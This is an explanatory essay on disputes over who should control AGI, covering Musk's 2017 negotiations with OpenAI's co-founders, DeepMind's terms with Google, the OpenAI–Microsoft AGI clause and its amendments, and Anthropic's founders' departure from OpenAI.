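Musk ended his email by saying he had "a really good feeling about this". A week later, on 20 September, Sutskever sent him and Altman a message titled "Honest Thoughts", also signed by Brockman. The two wrote that they had realised the day before, while considering their final commitment, that they had made a mistake. They still believed they were most likely to succeed with Musk, and to work with him they were willing to give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But they had been careless about what control of OpenAI would mean for the world, because planning for success had seemed "so hubristic".

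Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. They did not accuse him of lying, but they expected him to change his mind because of how he had behaved in the talks, especially over the post of chief executive. He said that he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the job so that everyone would know he was in charge. This is weak evidence, since many founders are touchy about titles, but someone who would not share the top job in a laboratory with no product was unlikely to find sharing it easier once the laboratory was close to AGI.

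Musk had apparently assured them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. That was a fair point in 2017, when losing Sutskever would have badly hurt OpenAI. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". Their threat to resign would then lose its force just as Musk's control began to matter. Their argument is stronger if AGI can do research, because its owner would need researchers less.

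They then wrote that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one. For the same reason, they argued, it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could create a different structure that avoided that possibility.

This argument requires only that Musk's intentions could change and that nobody could stop him if they did. It does not require him to be a bad man, or likelier than most people to abuse power. That is a strength, because his co-founders could not know what he would want in ten years, but they could read the rules for appointing directors. The argument is weaker in claiming that a better structure was available, because they did not describe one or show that it could raise billions of dollars. If it could not, refusing Musk might leave AGI to Hassabis,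 whom they said they also feared. They would then have needed to compare the two dangers, which the email does not do.

The argument against letting Musk become a dictator applies to anyone else, including Altman, and Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about him too. They wrote that Altman had been "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk and had stood his ground on long-term control when they were ready to ignore the issue. They hoped the two men would restrain each other, but they could not fully trust Altman's judgement because they did not understand what he wanted. He was also seeking the chief executive's title, and his reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* gives these questions as much weight as the ones about Musk. They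 show that the pair were not simply Altman's allies in a contest for the job, though they accused only Musk of seeking absolute control.

They also faulted themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pushed on control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of experts who dismiss AI safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI. This admission weakens their case a little, since it confirms that they were thinking about money. But by objecting they risked the deal that was meant to bring them that return.

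### Back to the nonprofit

Musk answered nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. He added, "Discussions are over." The court copy published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes a second message, sent 51 minutes after the first, in which Musk said he was not giving them an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

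Musk told the jury that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously". His complaint had some basis, because they had let him think they were close to agreement and, by their own account, had kept their concerns from him for fear of losing him. Still, nobody had signed anything, and it was better for them to object late to giving one man control of AGI than not to object at all.

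Musk's money gave him power that did not depend on votes. OpenAI says he withheld funding in the middle of the negotiations, and that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Ortutay dates Musk's contributions from December 2015 to May 2017, which is consistent with him stopping that summer, although he kept paying the rent on OpenAI's office until 2020.

By 22 September Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis they would like to keep the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee not to leave for another venture. Altman told her he had lost a lot of trust in them, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and needed ten days away to think. He thought OpenAI could raise tens of millions in donations, while Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions. One potential donor, presumably Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was "irked" by the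 move toward a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI abandoned it.

The dispute then turned to control of the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to show their commitment by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicit, normally a promise not to lure away an organisation's staff. They never agreed, partly because they worried that Musk himself could start a competitor without penalty. If this is accurate, Musk wanted more power over OpenAI even after he had dropped the for-profit, which weakens the view that his demands merely reflected an investor's stake.

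### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers built much of their case on what Brockman wrote privately during these months. On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". The lawyers presented this as worry about concealment. In the longer extract that OpenAI released, he seems more to be deciding not to make a false promise. He ranked a public benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third, and he preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla.

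Other lines that Brockman wrote are harder to defend. He predicted a nasty fight over any conversion and thought that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", he wrote. OpenAI replies that Musk knew he and Sutskever preferred a for-profit, that they never accepted Musk's terms, and that they considered removing him from the board but did not. Sutskever had felt that it would be morally wrong to kick him out. When OpenAI did create a for-profit arm in March 2019, Musk had already left by his own choice and the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, which falls some way short of stealing the charity.

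In his best-known entry, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put the line to him in court. Brockman's stake is now worth almost $30 billion. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) places the entry only days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, while AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* places it during the talks. If he wrote it in mid-September, when all four founders were openly discussing a for-profit, it was natural for him to wonder about his share. It would look worse if he wrote it after Musk's "final straw."

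AIChief quotes the surrounding lines of Brockman's journal. He wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Within a few sentences, he was thinking about escaping a difficult boss, who ought to lead, and becoming a billionaire. The journal makes it hard to believe that fear of an AGI dictatorship was his only reason for refusing Musk, but it does not show that he made the fear up, since he could have had all of these motives at once. His case against the board structure would be equally sound even if money had been his only motive.

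### What the witnesses said about 2017

The verdict was based on timing, so no court has decided whose account of the negotiation is right. Altman's most damaging claim was that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not commit to that in a contract. Brockman similarly testified that Musk rejected proposals to limit his authority, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026). Both men were defendants, but Zilis's notes show that Musk's partners asked for an ironclad limit in August, and "Honest Thoughts" shows that they still did not have one in late September. Musk denied wanting total control indefinitely, but that could be true even if he refused to sign. He probably did refuse an enforceable limit, whatever he intended to do later.

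Altman also described what he called a "particularly hair-raising moment". His co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk answered that he had not thought about it much, but maybe it should pass to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that the remark was about control of OpenAI. OpenAI's January post says he spoke of his children "controlling AGI", which sounds worse. An offhand answer to an unexpected question is poor evidence that Musk planned a dynasty, and he may have been describing the default, since ordinary shares pass to heirs unless their owner arranges otherwise. But his answer does suggest that he had asked for control of a company that might decide the fate of the world without considering who would control it after him.

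Brockman told the jury that he and Sutskever refused Musk unilateral control at a meeting in 2017. Musk's mood changed, and "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026) reports that Musk then took a painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had made and stormed out. The story is better evidence of Musk's temper than of his plans for AGI. Sutskever gave a milder account, testifying that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". He is perhaps the most useful witness on this point, because he had no obvious wish to flatter Altman, whom he had accused in a 2023 memo of a pattern of lying.

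Altman testified that the founders refused because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. But they also objected to Musk in particular. Altman said Musk was not a good fit for the company (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026), and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said in closing that the founders had refused to give control to any one person, "especially Elon Musk" (KTVU's *Live updates*). The difference matters because the general objection still applied to whoever ran OpenAI after Musk left. Brockman's account relied more on that general objection. He said that he and Sutskever would have accepted Musk as chief executive and majority owner, but could not give him "unilateral total control over the AGI" (*OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*). This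 is consistent with what they had offered through Zilis in August.

Musk told the court that the for-profit arm would have had a profit limit and would have shut down once somebody had "figured out" AGI (The Philadelphia Inquirer). That would have been an important safeguard, since the company he controlled would have closed before its technology gave him great power. But in his 2017 email, he pictured the new company's board "deciding the fate of the world", which is hard to reconcile with closing the company once AGI arrived. He also thought his co-founders really wanted to own as many shares in the company as possible. Their admission about money partly supports him, but in the same message they had offered to give up their equity.

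### Tesla as the counterweight to Google

OpenAI says that some weeks after the October talks, Musk called the failure of the for-profit plan a happy accident, because it could never have raised enough money, and urged a merger with Tesla to fund AGI. The merger would give OpenAI a budget of a billion dollars immediately and more each year. In November, Sutskever said he did not want Tesla to be the only strategy. Altman was willing to let Musk run his own effort inside Tesla and hoped to keep him on OpenAI's board without a conflict.

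For a while the founders considered an alternative, an initial coin offering, in which they would sell digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says it was meant to raise $10 billion and had Musk's support in mid-January 2018. By the end of the month neither side favored it. On 31 January, Karpathy sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called it "an imperfect measure". Within an hour Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". The only paths he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or both.

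Brockman preferred the first. He replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, that its greatest asset was "the moral high ground", and that it should try its best to remain a nonprofit. Late that night Karpathy made the case for Tesla to Musk. He argued that DeepMind alone had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, and that Google's parent company could easily afford it, while OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise money on that scale. If OpenAI published its research, Google would copy the results for free. If it built a product from scratch, the work would distract its researchers, and investors might push them in the wrong direction. Karpathy proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Its researchers would help Tesla build fully self-driving cars in two or three years, and the profits would pay for AGI. Musk forwarded this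 before dawn, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could "hold a candle to Google", and that even then its chance of becoming a counterweight was small.

Here Musk made the full argument from rival control: Google would have AGI unless somebody stopped it, and only Tesla, which he ran, had a chance of doing so. He may well have believed every step, since he admitted the odds were long even though this weakened his pitch. He was also right that donations would not be enough. But both he and Karpathy worked for the company that would benefit. The money depended on OpenAI's researchers first solving Tesla's own problem, and OpenAI says Musk had already borrowed several of them in early 2017 to work on Tesla's driver-assistance system, before hiring Karpathy away. Musk was also wrong that there was no other path. Microsoft invested $1 billion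 in OpenAI the year after his forecast, and another $12 billion later.

The merger would not have solved the problem of control either. In September, Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla had to maximise its shareholders' returns. A merger would have extended that duty to everything OpenAI did. Tesla was safer than Musk's earlier plan in one respect, because its board and many outside shareholders could, at least on paper, overrule him. But the shareholders had invested in a carmaker, and nobody had chosen them or the board to decide what should happen to AGI. OpenAI also says it refused because its staff did not want to work at Tesla.

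On 31 January Musk told the others that either they would fix things or his involvement would "drop to near zero". He said goodbye to the staff on 20 February, told them to pursue their own path to raising billions a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. A month later Zilis reminded him that he was still technically on the board and gave him a one-line resignation to send, effective 20 February.

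Musk says he left because he had lost confidence in his co-founders' motives, while Altman testified that Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects. The messages from September support Musk's account, as they show that he resented the idea of funding somebody else's start-up. Those from his last weeks at OpenAI fit Altman's account better. They are about Google, money and weak management, and Musk did not complain in them that anyone was abandoning the charity, whose work he was proposing to move into a listed company.

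Altman said Musk's departure raised morale among employees who had disliked his "hardcore" style, though he also recalled worries about funding and about whether Musk would "take a vengeance on us". Relations stayed polite for a time. In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft charter in which OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power", and Musk replied, "Sounds fine." But on 26 December Musk wrote again to Sutskever and Brockman, saying that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name is blacked out in the released copy.

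## Keeping AGI from a parent or partner company: DeepMind and Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Musk left OpenAI convinced that it could never raise enough money to compete with Google. DeepMind had secured funding by selling itself to Google in 2014, and OpenAI turned to Microsoft for funding in 2019. Both laboratories then had to worry that their funder might expect to control what it had paid for. Each tried to prevent its funder from controlling AGI by contract.

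### What Google agreed to in 2014

Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article that relies mostly on anonymous sources, the company had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. But Hassabis wanted Google's money and computers, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind both and keep it a separate entity.

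The most important term was the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted and both companies signed before the sale. Someone familiar with the deal told Hodson that it put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. Neither company named the board's members. A second source, close to both companies, said all three of DeepMind's founders (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on it. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

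If Hodson's sources were right, Google signed the kind of limit that Musk's co-founders could not get from him three years later. But the limit covered only a technology that did not exist, and Google owned everything else. As the only shareholder, it could set DeepMind's budget and replace its directors. New directors might have agreed to rewrite the contract, unless the barristers had given someone outside the two companies the power to enforce it. Someone would also have had to decide when a program had become AGI.

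DeepMind soon found that the agreement left a lot out. In 2016 it set up a health division under Suleyman to build software that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the work required patients' records, Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, which then absorbed DeepMind's. The panel could criticise DeepMind's work, but it had no power over what Google did with the division.

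Hassabis has said that the sale terms he negotiated also barred military use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 Google made a broader public promise not to build AI weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025 in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The post argued that democracies should lead the development of AI at a time of global competition. This resembles the argument about keeping AGI from a rival company, but here the rivals are countries. The 2018 promise was separate from the terms of the sale, so dropping it did not necessarily breach them.

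### The talks over independence

DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for more independence. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Singh (2021), *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, they suggested partly spinning DeepMind out as a separate company and using a legal structure like those of nonprofit groups. The online post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* quotes a Journal passage in which anonymous sources said the founders did not think "a single corporate entity" should control AI as powerful as theirs might become.

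It is a little puzzling that DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for another guarantee, since they already had a contract that was supposed to deny Google sole control of AGI. Perhaps they doubted that the contract would hold. Or they may have wanted freedom in the years before AGI, when Google could still redirect their work as it had done with health.

Google replied that independence made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind, which was a strong argument. In 2017, by Hodson's figures, DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, billed Alphabet, Google's parent company, £54 million for its services, and lost £282 million. Its staff cost more than OpenAI's leaders expected to need for everything in 2018. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise money elsewhere or persuade Google to keep funding a laboratory it no longer controlled. Google had bought the whole company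 from founders who could have refused to sell, and Google's managers had to answer to shareholders for what they did with it.

DeepMind also had less formal leverage. Many of its researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and if he had left, some of them might have gone to Facebook or Apple. Its victories at the board game Go and its work on proteins brought Google good publicity. Larry Page, whom Hodson called the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, was also sympathetic to DeepMind. Musk had tried to save DeepMind from Page, but Page was probably one of its best protectors inside Google. When Sundar Pichai replaced him as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, no contract obliged Pichai to be as sympathetic.

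Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work from then on. Such a board could hardly protect anyone from Google, though it might well catch a careless research project.

### Oversight or authority

The founders' stated reason leaves their motive unclear, because an independent DeepMind would also have been a single corporate entity. A spin-out would have spread control only if outsiders on its board had held enough votes to overrule or dismiss Hassabis.

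The available evidence about the Ethics Board suggests that the founders expected to help make its decisions. If all three had seats on it, they would have helped judge what their own laboratory could do with AGI. This fits Mallaby's account of Hassabis, in which a secluded group of elite scientists would handle the last stage of the work.

But the founders probably wanted more than money or freedom from scrutiny. Suleyman had invited outsiders to examine his health division when he didn't need to, and a nonprofit structure would normally have limited what the founders could earn. They seem to have been willing to let outsiders watch them, and they sincerely wanted Google to have less power. There is much less evidence that they offered anyone outside the company the power to overrule them.

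In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis became head of the combined Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist. Smith wrote for the news site Sifted that DeepMind had operated largely independently "until recently". The merger ended the separateness that Hassabis had negotiated in 2013, but it also put him in charge of Google's main AI research. He now had more authority than ever over how Google built AGI, though he had failed if he had wanted to put AGI beyond the reach of Google's management.

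### The clause in Microsoft's licence

OpenAI's founders were wary of Microsoft well before it became their main investor. In September 2016 Microsoft offered them $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and asked them to promote its AI software in return. Musk told an aide it would be worth far more than $50 million "not to seem like Microsoft's marketing bitch". Microsoft dropped the condition, according to the news site The Decoder. Musk was worried about OpenAI's reputation, and nobody in the exchange seems to have feared that Microsoft would end up with AGI.

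When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this idea through seven years of announcements. *The Microsoft-OpenAI AGI Clause Is Dead. What Was It Doing?* (monkfrom.earth) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened.

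The companies did not publish the contract, and descriptions of it differ. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models but not received AGI. Willison describes a harsher rule, under which Microsoft would have lost all its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. In either case, the rule was meant to stop a company that answered to shareholders from owning AGI, which OpenAI had been founded to share.

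OpenAI was in a better position to enforce its clause than DeepMind was to enforce the Review Agreement, because DeepMind would have had to assert a right against its owner. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which Microsoft did not appoint, could decline to license a new model. In practice, though, OpenAI's position was weakened by its dependence on Microsoft's data centres to train and run that model.

The definition of AGI was another weakness. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is good enough for a mission statement, but two companies could argue for years over "highly" and "most". They could also disagree about whether physical work counts, and whether the system must do a whole job alone or a person can check the results.

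In December 2024 the technology publication The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a more exact test for AGI. As Willison recounts it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to.

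This test measures the ability to make money, which is quite different from intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a very good search engine or coding assistant that could not do most human jobs. A laboratory might also build an AGI and use it only for its own research, which would earn nothing at first. The phrase "able to generate" leaves room for argument too, since someone has to forecast the profits of a product that may not yet be on sale. The profit test is therefore a poor safeguard against a powerful partner. It makes much more sense as protection for investors, who would get what OpenAI owed them before the clause could hurt them.

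### Who gains from declaring AGI

Under the original arrangement, OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights by announcing that it had achieved AGI. In a 2023 passage quoted by Willison, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's nonprofit board paying investors their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to running the company for humanity's benefit. The investors would complain but have no legal recourse, because they had agreed to these terms.

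OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and under the terms in force from October 2025 those payments were to stop at AGI. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, declaring AGI one year earlier would save it $10 billion. Declaring AGI would also free OpenAI to offer its models through any cloud company. Microsoft had the opposite incentive, to deny that even an extraordinary system was AGI.

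OpenAI had several reasons not to declare AGI falsely. Microsoft could have sued, or been slow to supply the computers OpenAI needed for its next model. Investors might also have stayed away after seeing a partner lose its rights overnight. And OpenAI's board had a decent claim to judge whether AGI had been reached, since the company's staff would see any new system first and know most about what it could do.

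A better defence of the original clause rests on the consequences of declaring AGI at the wrong time. If the board declared it too early, Microsoft would lose money on a useful product, but the rest of the world would lose very little. Declaring it too late would leave Microsoft with commercial rights to the technology that the clause was supposed to withhold. Someone who believes that AGI could give lasting power should prefer declaring too early, and so should want a judge who leans towards declaring.

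This defence is sound for Microsoft, but it assumes that AGI is safer with OpenAI alone. The clause excluded Microsoft from AGI without requiring OpenAI to share it or accept any outside check. The board could exclude Microsoft by its own decision and would then have been the only body in charge of AGI. Sutskever and Brockman had refused Musk that kind of power in 2017 because good intentions can change, and the same worry applies to a board. The worry is smaller for OpenAI's board, which had several members and a charitable purpose, but excluding Microsoft would not have reduced it.

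### An outside panel

Microsoft got a chance to change the clause in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit company and needed Microsoft's consent. OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion if it did not finish the restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The two companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September and a full agreement in October.

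OpenAI (2025) set out the new terms in a post on 28 October. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would have to stay below limits on computing power, but the companies set these far above what the leading models of the time required.

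The panel addressed the conflict of interest, because OpenAI could no longer save itself billions just by announcing that it had achieved AGI. But the panel could only reject a declaration, and nothing in the published terms allowed it to make one. If OpenAI kept quiet about a system, perhaps to avoid public alarm or regulation, the panel would have no declaration to examine. TBPN Digest's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure their partnership* (2025) pointed out that the two companies did not say who would sit on the panel. Experts whom both companies had to approve might judge fairly between them, but would not necessarily represent anyone else.

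By then, the panel's decision mattered much less for who would hold AGI, because Microsoft would keep OpenAI's models afterward. The decision would still end the revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer the models to software developers through its cloud. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if that had not already expired in 2030.

The one exception was models intended only for internal use. The agreement counted these as part of research, so on a plain reading Microsoft would lose its rights to them when the panel verified AGI. People who think one company could gain a decisive lead in AI worry most about a system that a laboratory keeps to itself and uses to improve its own AI. Under these terms, a verified declaration could have left OpenAI as the only company with rights to such a system.

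In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment to the agreement, under which Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

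He is right about the money. But OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or the research methods, so the panel may still have had a small role in deciding when Microsoft lost access to research. Even if it did, a declaration of AGI would no longer cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's products, as the original clause was meant to do.

| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decides | Effect on Microsoft |
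|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The charter's definition, at least in public | OpenAI's board | Its commercial rights do not extend to AGI |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | The same, but only after that test |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition, not published | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | It keeps models to 2032, but loses revenue payments, exclusivity and research access |
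| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody named | It keeps models to 2032 and capped revenue payments to 2030, whether or not AGI arrives |

### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

Musk has claimed in his lawsuit that Microsoft controls OpenAI. After the October agreement, Microsoft held about 27% of the for-profit company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. This was well short of a majority, and the nonprofit, not the shareholders, appointed the board.

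Microsoft had power over OpenAI because it supplied the computers, held a licence to the models and could block the restructuring. It had also helped Altman return to his job in November 2023. Microsoft could demand large concessions in return for its consent. But as far as the published terms show, it could not appoint OpenAI's chief executive or order the company to build a particular system. Musk's claim is therefore too strong, although he had reason to doubt that OpenAI was free to act against Microsoft's interests.

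Microsoft had a reasonable complaint about the original clause. It had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and built products on its models, and OpenAI could have cut it off by applying a vague definition of AGI. Any company in that position would want either an independent judge or a licence with a fixed end date. By April 2026, Microsoft had the fixed-term licence and had given up exclusivity.

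### Selling once and selling repeatedly

DeepMind's founders got their best terms from Google before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. Afterwards they could threaten to leave or appeal to Google's goodwill, but they had no shares left to bargain with. Hodson's sources said that Alphabet had delayed the founders' payments from the sale by two years, which gave them a reason to stay. When the founders asked for independence, they were asking Google to give up control it had bought, and they could offer little it didn't already have.

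OpenAI sold Microsoft a licence and a minority stake, so it could always offer Microsoft more, such as a longer licence or a larger order for computing. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In April 2026 OpenAI won the right to sell all its products through any cloud company. DeepMind never came close to such commercial independence from Google.

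But because OpenAI could keep bargaining, it could also trade away its safeguard, the AGI clause. The clause mattered a great deal to Microsoft, and OpenAI needed money and consent, so it could offer to weaken the clause in return. The public, for whom OpenAI had supposedly reserved AGI, was not represented in the negotiations, and nobody outside the two companies could insist on keeping the clause when both found it convenient to weaken it.

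The result may not be worse for the world. Under the first version of the agreement, OpenAI's board could have ended up with sole control of AGI. Under the latest, Microsoft will have the same released models until 2032. That is a little closer to the founders' hope in 2015 that several AIs of similar ability would keep one another in check. However, two large companies with a commercial alliance are a weak check on each other, and it is unclear whether the licence covers what OpenAI chooses to keep for itself.

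## Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI and design their own controls

Microsoft's 2019 investment also caused a quarrel inside OpenAI, because the laboratory's charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who led OpenAI's safety team, had started drafting the charter in early 2018 and had argued for this clause. During the talks with Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei had to get another colleague to confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this.

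Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with his sister Daniela, who worked there on safety and policy, and other colleagues. The next year they founded Anthropic, which has seven co-founders.

### Why Amodei left

Much of what outsiders know about the split comes from notes that Amodei kept for years under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on them in The New Yorker in April 2026, along with memos that Sutskever compiled in 2023. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei wrote the notes close to the events, which makes them more credible, but he was growing steadily angrier with Altman at the time and now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals.

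Some entries are about who would control AGI. In January 2018 Altman pitched a group of billionaires and other guests a cryptocurrency that holders could redeem "for the attention of the AGI". Amodei thought this absurd and asked whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the tokens. He later called the pitch one of many red flags about Altman that he should have taken more seriously. Amodei also recalled that when he asked Brockman about his priorities, Brockman said he wanted "money and power", which Brockman disputes. Amodei eventually concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

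He also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and commerce. By 2018 he thought the company had become "a rotating set of schemes to raise money" and needed to state clearly what it would and would not do. He had helped pitch the Microsoft deal to Bill Gates and was not against taking a large company's money, but he objected to a term that let an investor overrule a safety promise. He said the term betrayed "eighty per cent of the charter", which seems too strong, because OpenAI could have stopped competing and lent its staff to another laboratory without a merger. Still, Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to refuse if OpenAI ever wanted to merge with Google.

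The third explanation is rivalry over authority. After Musk left, Amodei and other researchers were unhappy working under Brockman, whom some found abrasive, and Sutskever, whom people generally thought principled but disorganised. Altman assured some of them that Brockman would have less power over staff. Without telling them, he had also agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would become chief executive and resign if they both asked him to. All three confirm the pact, though Brockman says it was informal and that Altman had offered it unprompted. Months after the Microsoft quarrel, according to the notes, Altman summoned the Amodeis and said he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying anything. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior".

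Some of Altman's defenders say that Amodei and Sutskever wanted his job and failed to get it. Amodei did gain the top job at a company by leaving, so his departure alone doesn't show whether he mainly wanted a safer laboratory or his own. The three explanations also overlap, because someone who distrusts the chief executive and thinks the company may build AGI will naturally want somebody else in charge. The notes do suggest that distrust of Altman became Amodei's main complaint and shaped how he saw the disputes about money and rank.

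### A bidding war between governments

The sharpest dispute about access to AGI began in 2017, three years before the split. Amodei had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to executives that AI laboratories avoid an arms race by forming a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. He recalls that Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and win.

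According to several interviews and records from the time, Brockman proposed instead that OpenAI could enrich itself by setting world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Brockman's goal was to create "a prisoner's dilemma" in which all nations had to fund OpenAI. Clark said this implicitly made it "kind of dangerous" not to give OpenAI money. The idea depends on each government's fear that a rival will pay and get AGI first, so even a government that would prefer nobody to have AGI might pay.

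Brockman says he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments. An OpenAI representative said people had discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations, "something akin to an International Space Station for AI". The representative called any stronger description "utterly ridiculous".

People involved say executives grew more excited about what staff called the "countries plan" and raised it with at least one potential donor. The executives abandoned the plan later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

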